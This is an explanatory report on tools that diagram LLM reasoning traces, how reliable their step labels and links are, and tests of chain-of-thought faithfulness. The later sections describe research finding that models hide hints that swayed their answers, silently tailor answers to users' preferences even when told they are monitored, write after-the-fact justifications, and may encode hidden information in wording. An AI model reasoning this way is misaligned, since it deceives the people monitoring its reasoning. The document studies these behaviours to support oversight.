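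Such a drawing is a good guide to the program. If the checking box ran, the program carried out a separate check. But the drawing doesn't show the reasoning within a single call. If the model in the solving box wrote "Wait, let me double-check", as it did in the clips trace, the drawing would leave out that check. Li and colleagues' complaint about LangGraph's basic flow charts is therefore fair for someone trying to understand a trace, but a developer looking for a fault in the program may need this kind of chart.

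In ReasonGraph, the user picks one of six reasoning methods, and the tool prompts the model to put tags around each step of its answer. A program then reads the tags and draws the steps as a diagram with Mermaid.

| Method | What the model has to write | Shape of the drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Thoughts | One step after another | A single line of boxes |
| Self-refine | A first attempt, then improved versions | A line with refinement steps |
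| Least-to-Most | Simpler sub-questions, answered in order | One level for each sub-question |
| Self-consistency | Several solutions and a majority vote | Parallel lines that meet at the answer |
| Tree-of-Thoughts | Alternatives at each stage, in varying numbers | An uneven tree |
| Beam search | The same number of alternatives at each stage, with scores | An even tree with one path highlighted |

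The diagram's shape depends on the reasoning method the user picks from the menu, unless they press the "Meta Reasoning" button, which lets the model choose. For the clips problem, Least-to-Most would give a box with the question of how many clips Natalia sold in May, then a box with the question of how many she sold in total. Self-consistency would give several copies of the same short sum and a vote. These differences come from the instructions, so they aren't evidence of how the model would approach the problem without them.

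Self-consistency relies on a vote among separate attempts. If a model writes all the attempts in one response, it can copy the earlier ones, so their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

ReasonGraph diagrams the model's response, which a reasoning model writes after its trace. The model may already have solved the problem, in text that the provider withholds, before it writes the tagged steps. The diagram would then show how the model presented the solution rather than how it found it.

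### A tree that scores itself

ReasonGraph's beam-search drawing is the easiest to misread, because it looks like the record of an algorithm. In ordinary beam search, a program keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, say three. It extends each of them in several ways, scores all the results, keeps the three with the highest scores, and repeats. The scores might come from the probabilities the model gave its tokens, or from a separate checker.

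Li and colleagues instead prompt the model to use "Beam Search reasoning". They tell it to score each step between 0 and 1 by how promising it is, but to explore every path fully regardless of the scores. This removes the defining feature of beam search, which is dropping low-scoring paths early.

In their example, a user asks how a journalist could become a book editor. The model suggests gaining experience and contacts in publishing, and scores this approach 0.7. It then describes two ways of doing so. Freelance proofreading gets 0.6, and its likely result gets 0.5 because the work may pay badly at first. A publishing qualification followed by an internship gets 0.7, and its result gets 0.8. The path scores are the sums:

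$$0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.8 \qquad\qquad 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 2.2$$

The model also gives a score of 0.9 to a second approach, specialising in a subject the journalist already knows. ReasonGraph highlights the path with the highest total score.

The model that wrote the suggestions also produced all these numbers. No program tested the options, and nothing in the example explains why an internship scores 0.8 rather than 0.6. In the raw output that Li and colleagues show, the score is part of the tag that opens a step. Because a model writes from left to right, it wrote the score before the text that the score is meant to rate. The branches are also not independent, since the model writes each one with the previous ones in its context.

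The tree may still be a convenient way to read a list of options with their advantages and drawbacks. Li and colleagues make the stronger claim that it helps users understand the basis for the final solution. The tree shows the arithmetic behind the highlighted path, but the model might have made the same recommendation without the scores, and the drawing wouldn't show this. Running the prompt ten times would be a simple first test. If the scores and the winning path change from run to run, the scores are not very reliable.

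A program could run a real search by calling the model separately for each branch, scoring the results and dropping the weak branches. A log of those calls would give a tree of the search, including the dropped branches.

### Cutting a finished trace into steps

ReTrace, Hippo and ReasoningLens use a second model to organise a trace that a reasoning model has already written. This lets the first model reason without being told what structure to use, but each tool needs a way to determine what counts as a step, and the tools do this very differently.

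ReTrace starts a new step at every line break. This is simple and always gives the same result, but the steps can be very uneven. Felder and colleagues print a trace for another GSM8K problem, in which Betty wants a $100 wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents twice as much, and the question is how much more she needs. One line of the trace works out the grandparents' gift in three sentences, which ReTrace counts as a single step. Later the model checks its answer with an equation spread over nine lines, one of which is just "She has 50," and ReTrace counts each line as a separate step.

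ReasonDiag splits the trace into sentences. Its developers tested it on 13 traces containing 2,030 sentences, or about 156 per trace. That is too many boxes to read one by one, but sentence-level steps are more useful for finding exactly where an error entered.

*ReasoningLens* splits the trace into "planning units" at words and phrases that often mark a change of direction, such as "but", "wait", "alternatively" and "try another approach". In the clips trace, a new unit would begin at "Wait, let me double-check". A long calculation with no such word would stay in one piece, and a "but" in the middle of an explanation could cause an unwanted split. The method also needs the original wording, because a summariser may well drop words like "wait".

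*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Hippo, a tool that groups the text of a reasoning trace by topic. Hippo ignores the trace's own paragraphs because several of them may deal with the same subject. It gives the text to GPT-4o in segments, since models tend to do worse on very long inputs, and GPT-4o inserts tags to mark topics and the branches below them. For a question about where to travel in spring, beach destinations might be one topic, with quieter beaches as a branch.

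*Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by prompting the model to write in separate steps from the start. The prompt, like ReasonGraph's, may change the reasoning the user wanted to see.

### Labelling the steps

ReTrace's labels come from a study of DeepSeek-R1 by Marjanović and colleagues, who found that its traces usually go through the same phases. Felder and colleagues renamed the phases to make them easier to understand. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the numbered steps and the phase definitions, and returns the step numbers that belong to each phase and subphase, a label for each, and a short summary. A program then uses the step numbers to restore the original lines, so the text at the bottom level of the diagram is DeepSeek's own.

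The wallet trace comes out like this:

1. **Problem Definition & Scoping.** The model works out the three known amounts: $50 that Betty has, $15 from her parents and $30 from her grandparents.
2. **Initial Solution & Exploration.** It adds them to get $95 and subtracts this from $100, which leaves $5. Gemini divides the phase into "Decomposition & Execution" and "First Answer".
3. **Iterative Refinement & Verification.** The model writes "Let me double-check", which Gemini labels "Pausing to Rethink". It repeats the calculation and rereads the question, and Gemini labels these passages "Correction", although there was nothing to correct. Then it solves 50 + 15 + 30 + *M* = 100 and again finds 5, under the label "Try Alternative".
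4. **Final Answer.** The model writes "I think $5 is correct", which Gemini labels "Stating Confidence".

Traces without any checking skip the third phase. Here it takes up about two thirds of the steps, partly because of those nine short lines of algebra. The diagram shows that most of this trace comes after the first answer, which would take a while to notice in the raw text.

The phases suit DeepSeek-R1 because Marjanović and colleagues found them in its traces. They might not fit a model that reasons differently. ReTrace also requires each phase to be an unbroken run of steps, so if a model reconsiders what the question means halfway through its checks, the diagram has no natural place for a second round of problem definition.

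ReasonDiag labels each sentence by function, using eight functions that include planning, recalling facts, computing, expressing uncertainty and checking. The same label can occur anywhere in the trace, so the labels make it easy to find every calculation, for instance, but show less clearly how the reasoning progresses overall. ReasonDiag therefore also has a model group the sentences into sections with short titles.

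*ReasoningLens* turns its distinction between strategy and execution into two levels of boxes. The upper level, exploration, has three main kinds of step:

- Decomposition splits the problem into smaller ones.
- Backtracking abandons a failed approach and returns to an earlier point.
- Validation checks a result.

The lower level, exploitation, consists of retrieving knowledge, carrying out a procedure, and stating a result for later use. A language model first groups neighbouring planning units into larger spans and gives each span a role. These spans become the main boxes in the diagram, and opening a box shows the detailed steps inside.

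In the clips trace, the plan would count as decomposition, "24 clips in May" as a stated result, and both double-checks as validation. A reader would see the false statement about 1.5 only after opening the second check.

Hippo's labels name subjects rather than kinds of step. For a trace about a friend who overstays their welcome, they can show that the cost of food came up, but not how much of the trace was checking. The right scheme depends on the reader's purpose. Someone studying overlong traces needs to see the checks, while someone taking advice from a model probably cares more about which considerations its reasoning included.

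### Linking the steps

An arrow between two boxes could mean that one step came after the other, or that it depended on the other. Many diagrams do not make clear which. Pather and colleagues define an arrow in Vis-CoT as a direct logical consequence, but for an ordinary trace the program just joins each step to the next:

$$E = \{(v_i, v_{i+1}) \mid i = 1, \ldots, n-1\}$$

where $E$ is the set of arrows and $v_1$ to $v_n$ are the steps in order. In the wallet trace, this would draw an arrow from "She has 50" to "Gets 15 from parents". The second fact does not follow from the first, since both come from the question.

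ReasonDiag tries to find the actual dependencies between steps, which a reader needs in order to trace what a wrong statement affected. For each step that makes a checkable claim, it gives a language model the question and all the text so far, and asks which earlier steps the claim relies on. In the clips trace, the sum of 72 should link back to 48 and 24. The check that multiplies 48 by 1.5 should link to 48 and to the claim about 1.5, but not to 24. A chain would hide this difference because it would attach the second check to the end of the first.

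ReasoningLens uses different links for moving forward, backtracking and "detached verification". The last seems a good description of the double-checks in the clips trace, which confirm the answer without adding to it.

Hippo also links the diagram to the answer by highlighting related boxes in the tree when the user points at a sentence in the answer. GPT-4o makes these links by judging whether the sentence follows from a piece of the reasoning. A sentence can follow from a passage that had no effect on it, for instance if the model would have given the same advice without that passage. Pang and colleagues therefore overstate what the links show when they describe them as showing how reasoning steps influence conclusions. The dependencies in ReasonDiag don't establish influence either, because a model infers them from the text.

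### Diagrams that users can edit

Hippo and Vis-CoT also let users change the model's answer through the diagram. Hippo shows the tree one box at a time and stops where the user might know something the model does not. If the trace contains the question "Wait, what is the user's budget?", the user can answer it. Hippo skips questions that are very similar to earlier ones. Users can also rewrite, add or delete boxes. Hippo then puts the edited text where DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning would normally go, and the model writes a new answer from there.

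Pang and colleagues describe a pipeline that fetches the reasoning before organising it, although the gradual display can give the impression that the user is watching the model think.

Vis-CoT lets users flag a doubtful step, add a new one ("grafting") or remove one ("pruning"). Pruning a step also deletes every step reached by following the arrows from it. In a simple chain, this removes all later steps, including correct ones that didn't depend on the mistake. The model then continues from the remaining steps. Vis-CoT can also draw steps larger or smaller according to a confidence score, which is the average log-probability of the step's tokens. This score measures how predictable the wording was to the model, so a false statement in predictable wording would still score well.

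Editing a trace is harder with closed models. Anthropic attaches an encrypted copy of the reasoning to each response and requires users to return it unchanged. If the response omits the visible text, anything a user writes in its place has no effect. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes further limits on changing the conversation around a block of reasoning. For Claude Fable 5.2, these limits apply to all API accounts. OpenAI drops stored reasoning from GPT-6.2 and later models if the user has edited what came before it. Both companies say they do this to stop others from training models on the reasoning. A tool like Hippo could still paste edited text into an ordinary prompt, but the model would read it as part of the question and then do its own reasoning.

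### Choosing a layout

Felder and colleagues began with three designs for ReTrace: a conventional diagram of boxes and arrows, a set of nested blocks that filled the screen, and a timeline. They split the traces by hand for these prototypes, then showed the prototypes to four experts, three in machine learning and one in visualisation. Each expert tried all three designs and the plain text, completed tasks and gave an interview.

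Felder and colleagues then dropped the boxes and arrows. One expert liked having arrows to follow, but the others preferred the clear order of the timeline or the overview that the blocks gave. In dense traces, the arrows crossed and the experts had to search for the next box, whereas they could read the other two designs from left to right or top to bottom. Reasoning traces also rarely split into parallel paths, and if nearly every arrow means "this came next", the order on the page can convey the same thing.

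Four people's opinions of early prototypes are enough to choose between designs for one tool, but not to rule out arrows in general. The argument is also weaker for arrows that show dependencies, because readers can't infer dependencies from the order of the steps. ReasonDiag keeps these arrows, and its users similarly complained that many crossing lines made it hard to tell which steps were connected. It partly addresses this by letting users hide less important steps and highlighting one step's connections at a time.

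The two designs that ReTrace kept have opposite weaknesses. The nested view starts with one block per phase, all the same size. Clicking a block opens it to show its subphases and then the original lines. In the wallet trace, the one-line final phase would get as much space as the long series of checks, although a separate bar chart shows the true proportions. The sequence is also less obvious, but each block gives the range of steps it covers.

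In the timeline, a phase's width depends on its number of steps, so the checks would fill about two thirds of the bar. The final answer would be a sliver, easy to miss and awkward to click. The widths also depend on the line breaks, which are uneven. If DeepSeek had written its algebra as one paragraph, the checking phase would look much shorter with the same content.

ReasonDiag's overview is another kind of timeline, with a small circle for each step. Red arcs run forward from a step the tool flags as wrong to later steps that rely on it. Grey arcs run backward from expressions of doubt to the steps they concern. In a long trace, a cluster of grey arcs may show where the model kept revising its work, which a row of phases would not show.

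In the settings that Li and colleagues show, each ReasonGraph box holds at most eight lines of 40 characters, so a step longer than 320 characters will not fit. Users can raise these limits, but larger boxes make a tree harder to take in at a glance. ReTrace, ReasonDiag and Hippo all let the reader return to the original text. This is probably the most useful feature to look for when choosing a tool, because it lets a reader who doubts a label check it against the text.

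### Mapping many traces at once

A diagram of one trace cannot show whether that trace is typical. A model may solve the clips problem directly in one run and take a roundabout route in the next. *Landscape of Thoughts* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) draws many traces on a single two-dimensional map. For a multiple-choice question, the tool measures how close the reasoning so far is to each possible answer at each stage of a trace, and uses these measurements to plot the stage as a point. Stages that lean towards the same answer tend to lie near each other, so readers can see whether runs settle on an answer early or late.

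Suppose a model attempts a multiple-choice version of the clips problem 100 times. The map might show most runs moving towards 72 and a smaller group moving towards 24, perhaps because those runs stopped after finding May's sales. A reader could not confirm that explanation from the map, because its points have no readable steps attached, or spot a run that reached 72 with a false statement about 1.5. Felder and colleagues also note that such landscapes show a model's large-scale behaviour but not the content of its steps. Compressing many measurements into two dimensions also distorts some distances, so two groups may be closer together or further apart than they look on the map.

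*ReasoningLens* collects the labelled trees from many runs, merges similar paths, and has a language model write a profile of how the reasoning model tends to behave, such as how often it backtracks and how reliable its checks are. Unlike a landscape, the profile is tied to kinds of step, but any systematic mistake in the labels would carry over into it.

Maps and single-trace diagrams work well together. Someone investigating the runs that ended at 24 could find them on the map and then diagram a few. This is safer than diagramming the first available trace and assuming it shows the model's usual method.

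## Checking the diagram against the text

Each stage of making a diagram can introduce its own kind of mistake. If the clips trace contained the sentence "The total is 72, but I should double-check", a program that splits text only at full stops would put the result and the plan in the same box, and a single label would describe only one of them. A label can also be wrong, like Gemini's "Correction" in the wallet trace. Links can be missing or invented. For example, an arrow from "24 clips in May" to the check that multiplies 48 by 1.5 would wrongly suggest that the check had tested the May figure.

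A diagram's summaries can leave out doubts the model expressed. *When the Chain Breaks* describes a DeepSeek-R1 trace about a New York Yankees baseball player's 1977 season. The model recalled some statistics with remarks like "but I'm not sure", then later restated them as fact without any new evidence. A box that summarised only the later statement would match the text but still mislead readers. The model also gathered facts about another player, Roy White, but dropped him before making the comparison, which a title such as "Compare candidates" would hide.

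### Labels and overall shape

*ReasoningLens*, published in June 2026, introduces a benchmark of 130 long traces for measuring such mistakes. GPT-5.4 produced a reference diagram for each trace, and people reviewed the results and discarded doubtful cases. Five other models then labelled the same traces. The benchmark covers only the main boxes, which have five types: splitting up the problem, reasoning, intermediate answer, check and final answer.

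Node-type accuracy is the share of boxes with the right type. To calculate it, a program pairs each reference box with a predicted box if the text they share is at least half of all the text the two boxes cover. The average accuracy was 75.0 per cent, ranging from 70.9 for Gemma 4 26B to 79.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Other boxes might have the wrong boundaries, because the score excludes any box without a match. If only 32 of the 40 boxes had a match, an accuracy of 75 per cent would mean that 24 boxes were correct, 8 had the wrong label and 8 were not scored.

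Graph similarity also takes the arrows into account:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{d}{Z}$$

Here $d$ is the smallest number of changes needed to turn one diagram into the other, and $Z$ is the total number of boxes and arrows in both. A change adds, deletes or relabels one box or arrow. The average similarity was 69.7 per cent. If each diagram had 40 boxes and 40 arrows, $Z$ would be 160, and a score of 69.7 per cent would correspond to about 48 changes. This score is less impressive than it sounds, because a diagram with the right shape and every label wrong would still score at least 50 per cent.

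These scores may also be too high. Reviewers judged whether GPT-5.4's labels were defensible, which is an easier test to pass than matching labels the reviewers had chosen themselves. Discarding ambiguous traces probably made the task easier too.

### Missing and invented links

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) tested links separately in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*. Their method, PARC, links each step to its premises, the smallest set of earlier steps sufficient to verify it.

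One test compared the links GPT-4o drew in short maths solutions by Llama 3.1 8B with reference links from OpenAI's o1-preview. Two of the researchers inspected 71 of o1-preview's premise annotations and disagreed with four. GPT-4o found 94 per cent of the reference links on GSM8K and 90 per cent on the harder MATH problems. But 14 per cent of the links it drew on GSM8K, and 31 per cent on MATH, were not in the reference.

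Mukherjee and colleagues consider a missing premise much worse than an extra one, because an extra sentence does not stop anyone from verifying a step. That is reasonable for an automatic checker, but in a diagram an extra premise appears as an arrow between steps that are not really connected. A reader may follow that arrow, and an error flag can spread along it to a step that the error does not affect.

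The prompt also affects which links appear in the diagram. The figures above come from asking for all of a step's premises at once. When the researchers asked GPT-4o about each pair of steps separately, it tended to add indirect links. In the clips trace, this could produce an arrow from "half as many" straight to 72, although "half as many" affects the sum only through the 24.

Long traces are harder. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, labelled 31 by hand, about 2,100 steps, using 14 kinds of link. The best model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 score of 0.646 for links, even though people had already divided the traces into steps for it. On 30 other traces, a person corrected links that models had drawn, and the models' F1 against the corrected version was 0.869. The difference in traces may explain part of the gap, but Lee and colleagues also expect lower scores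 against labels made from scratch. People seem to leave plausible links unchanged when correcting a model's work, which is another reason to be cautious about the reviewed labels in the ReasoningLens benchmark.

*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Llama 3.1 8B judged how pairs of steps were related, and two people and a Claude model independently labelled 95 of the pairs. Llama agreed with the majority vote of the three on 85.3 per cent of these pairs, while the two people agreed with each other on 84.2 per cent.

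The sample provides little evidence about missing links, though. It included only 19 pairs that Llama had left unlinked, and the panel saw a link in three of them. A 60-step trace has 1,770 pairs, and if 1,000 of those were unlinked, the same rate would mean about 160 missing links. Nineteen pairs are too few to make that estimate reliable, but the 85.3 per cent figure does not rule it out.

### Finding errors in the steps

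Some diagrams also flag steps that seem wrong. In the ReasoningLens benchmark, GPT-5.4 inserted errors into traces where it had found none, and the same five models tried to detect them. Their overall F1 scores ranged from 66.3 to 82.3 per cent, and scores varied widely by type of error.

| Type of error | Lowest F1 (%) | Highest F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe content or leaked information | 89.9 | 98.5 |
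| Needless repetition ("overthinking") | 80.6 | 87.2 |
| Arithmetic, syntax and other formal errors | 46.2 | 86.0 |
| Wrong facts or definitions | 39.0 | 65.1 |
| Faulty logic | 34.6 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best model at finding logical errors, found only 48.2 per cent of them. Natural errors may be even harder to find than planted ones. In Mukherjee and colleagues' GSM8K tests, GPT-4o classified 87 per cent of steps correctly in solutions with planted errors, but only 65 per cent in solutions with natural errors.

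ReasonDiag, from March 2026, links checkable sentences to their premises as PARC does, then tests each one with outside tools. To check facts, a program called Loki turns a sentence into web searches and sorts the results into evidence for it, evidence against it and irrelevant material. If the sources conflict or there are none, ReasonDiag flags the sentence. To check logic, GPT-5 translates the sentence and its premises into formulas, then into code for Z3, a program that tests whether formulas are consistent.

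In the clips trace, Z3 should catch the false statement about 1.5, because it contradicts the question. ReasonDiag might also flag the step from 48 friends to 48 clips. According to *When the Chain Breaks*, even a small leap or unstated assumption triggers a flag. Z3 is exact, but it checks GPT-5's translation, so a mistake in the translation can cause a false alarm or hide an error.

The developers tested ReasonDiag on 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, which people had labelled as right or wrong. They compared it with simply prompting GPT-5 for a yes-or-no judgement on each sentence. Recall is the share of real errors that a method flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real errors.

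| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 0.801 | 0.306 | 0.386 |
| Plain prompt | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.470 |

At these rates, in a trace with 20 wrong sentences, ReasonDiag would find 16 and raise about 36 false alarms, while the plain prompt would find 13 and raise about 17. ReasonDiag's advantage in recall is also uncertain with so few traces. Its recall was higher on seven traces, the same on three and lower on three.

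### How one wrong flag spreads

Links help to find errors that are invisible in a single step. Suppose the clips trace had contained 48 / 2 = 26. The next sum, 48 + 26 = 74, would be correct arithmetic based on a wrong number. Mukherjee and colleagues call this an accumulation error. In GSM8K solutions with naturally occurring errors, GPT-4o recognised 13 per cent of such steps when it read the whole solution so far. With PARC, it first identified the premises, and a program then marked apparently correct steps that depended on wrong ones. This raised the figure to 45 per cent.

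The same mechanism spreads false alarms. In one of ReasonDiag's test traces, the model wrote that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers. This is true of positive integers (for example, 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 = 21 − 6). But the web search found a related but not equivalent claim, and Loki treated it as evidence against the statement. ReasonDiag then flagged a run of 18 steps. Across all 13 traces, 44.48 per cent of false alarms had spread from an earlier step.

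The developers still prefer high recall. They argue that if the tool misses an error, users may misunderstand the trace or have to search all of it, whereas a false alarm only adds an item to a much shorter list. Users can also follow a run of flags back to its source, where clearing one box may clear 18 boxes.

This is persuasive when the list is short. But the trace about triangular numbers had 150 checkable sentences, and its two runs of flags covered 18 and 98 steps, so the flags hardly narrowed the search. More than half of all false alarms had not spread from another step, and users would have to clear those one at a time.

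A real error may not affect the answer. Lee and colleagues found that 79.6 per cent of wrong steps in reasoning models' traces had no path of links to a final answer, often because the model had changed its approach or corrected itself. Of the rest, 6.0 per cent led to a correct answer and 14.4 per cent to a wrong one. Missing links would make errors look more harmless than they are, so the researchers inspected 30 of the apparently unused errors and found that a missing link explained about 10 per cent of them. The paths show which steps the written reasoning relies on, and the network may have relied on something else.

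### When there is no single right diagram

People do not always agree on how to label a trace. The four annotators in *ReasoningFlow* agreed closely, scoring 0.885 for step labels and 0.919 for links, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But they were also among the paper's authors, and all worked from traces divided into the same steps. They still disagreed about a sentence that proposed using the midpoint formula, which one labelled reasoning and another planning.

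Other studies found less agreement. In *MR-Align* (2025), two people gave each of 775 steps one or two labels for its role in the reasoning. They chose identical labels for about 51 per cent of the steps. The figure rose to 83 per cent when counting steps where one person's labels included all of the other's. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), annotators classified whole traces as formal reasoning, everyday reasoning or a mixture. Their agreement was 0.29 on a similar chance-corrected scale, and 0.48 after a change to the scheme.

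Narrower questions seem easier. Annotators for *GRACE* (2026) scored 0.82 when judging whether a step was true to the source text, and 0.75 when naming the type of error. A reader who would label a step "planning" where the diagram has "reasoning" has therefore not necessarily found a mistake, but a box containing a result the trace never reached is wrong under any scheme.

### A routine for checking

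Few readers will check every box, but it is usually practical to check the ones that a conclusion depends on:

1. Start at the final answer and follow the links back to find the decisive boxes. Add the first box in any run of error flags, and any check that the answer seems to rely on.
2. Open the original text behind each of these boxes, including the sentences just before and after it in case the cut is in the wrong place. Before looking at the arrows, note which earlier steps the text uses, since it is easy to accept a plausible link.
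3. Compare the box with the text. Reviewers in *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) answered two useful questions about each step: is this the most appropriate label, and does the step list all the earlier steps it depends on and no others? Also check that the summary keeps any doubt or condition.
4. Rebuild the diagram with a model from another developer, using the same cuts and label definitions. Read the text wherever the two versions differ.

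Rebuilding a diagram is fairly cheap. Lee and colleagues spent about $2,600 labelling 1,260 traces, or roughly $2 each. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that measures agreement between any two annotators, human or AI. On records of AI agents at work, two models chose the same label 91 per cent of the time.

Some disagreement between models over how to label reasoning steps is normal. *TRACES* (2026) compared GPT-4o mini's labels for 1,000 steps with those of three other models, and the chance-corrected agreement scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.60. Agreement doesn't prove that a label is correct, because two models can make the same mistake.

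A reader can also compare the conclusions that each version supports. Lee and colleagues relabelled DeepSeek-R1's competition maths traces with GPT-5.1 in place of Gemini. The share of errors with no path to an answer barely changed, from 89.3 to 89.7 per cent, but the share that led to a wrong answer fell from 7.0 to 1.1 per cent. Both versions therefore support the finding that most errors went unused, but the estimate of how many did harm depended heavily on which model drew the links.

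## Checking whether the written reasoning drove the answer

A diagram can pass every check in the previous section and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. If a model memorised the clips problem in training, it might answer 72 no matter what reasoning it wrote first. A diagram of its trace could match the text perfectly even though the sums had no effect on the answer.

Felder and colleagues write that the tool "makes no observation to the accuracy of the reasoning trace" as an account of what happens inside the network. Later in the paper, though, they credit such pictures with "revealing the real, iterative path to an answer". The disclaimer is safer to rely on, because nothing in their work tests whether the text matches the computation.

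To test whether the written reasoning drove the answer, researchers have to change either the question, to see whether the trace mentions the change, or the trace, to see whether the answer changes too.

### Planted hints

In a hint test, the tester asks a model the same question with and without a hint towards a particular answer. If the answer changes to the hinted one, the hint probably had an effect, and the tester can check whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues made this test well known with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). Hints of this kind lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the hints and instead contained plausible arguments for the wrong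 answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reasoning models mention, in their written reasoning, hints that changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

A tester might add "A Stanford professor guessed 96" to the clips problem. A model could switch to 96 and justify it by writing that Natalia also sold 48 clips in May. A diagram of that trace would show the misreading but not the professor's guess.

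*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test on 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The scenarios ask about contestable matters, such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and a cue reveals which side the user favours. The cue is either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer it. It appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, as if the model had searched the user's inbox.

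A passing mention of the preference does not count as disclosure in this test. The trace has to state an intention to tailor the answer to it. The main measure is the share of all answers that follow the cue without such a statement:

$$\text{unverbalised adoption} = \text{CFR} \times (1 - \text{VCR})$$

CFR is the share of answers that follow the cue, and VCR is the share of those answers whose traces state the intention. If 50 of 100 answers follow the cue and 20 of those 50 have traces that state the intention, then CFR × (1 − VCR) = 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3.

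All 15 models stated the intention more often when the cue was in the user's message than when it came from a tool, although the wording was identical. The gap in VCR ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. All 15 also stated the intention more often for plain summaries than for raw material.

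Some of the silent agreement may be coincidence. Each scenario appears with cues for both sides, so a model that ignored the cues and always took the same side would agree with half of them. On average across models, answers followed the cue 43 to 58 per cent of the time, depending on the condition. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only cases where the model took no side when it had no cue, but they can't rule out coincidence for any single answer. The absolute rates also depend on the AI judge, since a second judge found more disclosure in every model. The differences between conditions are more reliable, and matter to anyone drawing the trace of an agent that reads files and emails.

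Results for closed models come mainly from their developers. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audits still find unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. The companies use different tests, so their results don't show which model's reasoning is more faithful.

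### Cutting and damaging the trace

Hint tests look for influences that the written reasoning leaves out. To find out whether the reasoning itself affects the answer, a tester has to change it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues made a model answer after only part of its reasoning, inserted mistakes, reworded the text and replaced it with filler. How much the reasoning mattered depended heavily on the task. It changed the model's answer less than 10 per cent of the time on three of the eight sets of questions, but more than 60 per cent of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems.

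An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored its written reasoning. If a tester cuts the clips trace just after the first 72, the model will probably still answer 72. That would show that it didn't need the double-checks, but it may still have needed the earlier sums. Cutting the trace before "24" would be a better test of whether it needed those sums. If the tester instead changes 24 to 26 and the model still answers 72, it may have ignored the trace, or it may have read it and corrected the error.

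Davies and Bearman describe three ways in which a trace can misrepresent a model, and no single test detects them all. A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it, which hint tests can expose. It may need the extra computation that writing allows, without describing that computation in words. To test for this, researchers damage the words and check whether accuracy falls as expected. A model may also hide information in its choice or order of words, in which case rewording the trace without changing its meaning should lower accuracy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not yet report results from a full set of these tests.

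Researchers can also test single sentences, which the next section covers, or compare the trace with readouts from inside the network. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes another method, in which researchers make a model unlearn the knowledge behind a step and check whether its answer changes.

### Faithfulness as information flow

Most of these tests need a hint or an edit designed for the task. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) propose a definition of faithfulness that applies to any task. They treat a run as a prompt $P$, a chain of thought $C$ and an answer $A$. Reasoning is faithful if information from the prompt reaches the answer through the chain of thought, $P \to C \to A$, and unfaithful if some of it reaches the answer directly, $P \to A$. They set three requirements for a faithful trace.

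| Requirement | Meaning | What one would expect for the clips problem |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The trace is enough to predict the answer | Another model that sees only the trace predicts 72 |
| Completeness | Given the trace, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer | A hint of 96 changes the answer only if its influence appears in the trace |
| Necessity | The answer depends causally on the trace | Changing the trace's 24 to 26, and its later sums to match, leads to 74 |

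A trace can meet one requirement and fail another. If a model memorised the answer, its clips trace could be sufficient without being necessary.

Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency as the entropy $H(A \mid C)$, a separate model's remaining uncertainty about the answer when it sees only the trace. Sufficiency is easy to achieve, because almost any trace that states its answer will pass.

For completeness, one of their measures blocks the answer's attention to the prompt and compares the answer's probabilities with and without the block:

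$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid C)\big)$$

This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. Suppose the clips prompt contains the professor's 96. With the prompt in view, the model gives 96 a probability of 0.8 and 72 a probability of 0.2. With the prompt blocked, it gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.9), or about 2 bits, so the hint has a strong direct effect.

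A low score is less conclusive, because blocking attention does not remove information that the trace's positions have already taken in from the prompt. If those positions carry the professor's 96 to the answer without the words mentioning it, the measure counts that information as having passed through the trace, although it would not be visible to a reader or in a diagram.

The matching measure of necessity blocks the trace instead. Another pair of measures uses gradients to calculate the shares of the answer's sensitivity that fall on the prompt's tokens and on the trace's tokens. These shares are not adjusted for length, so a long trace may score well partly because it has more tokens.

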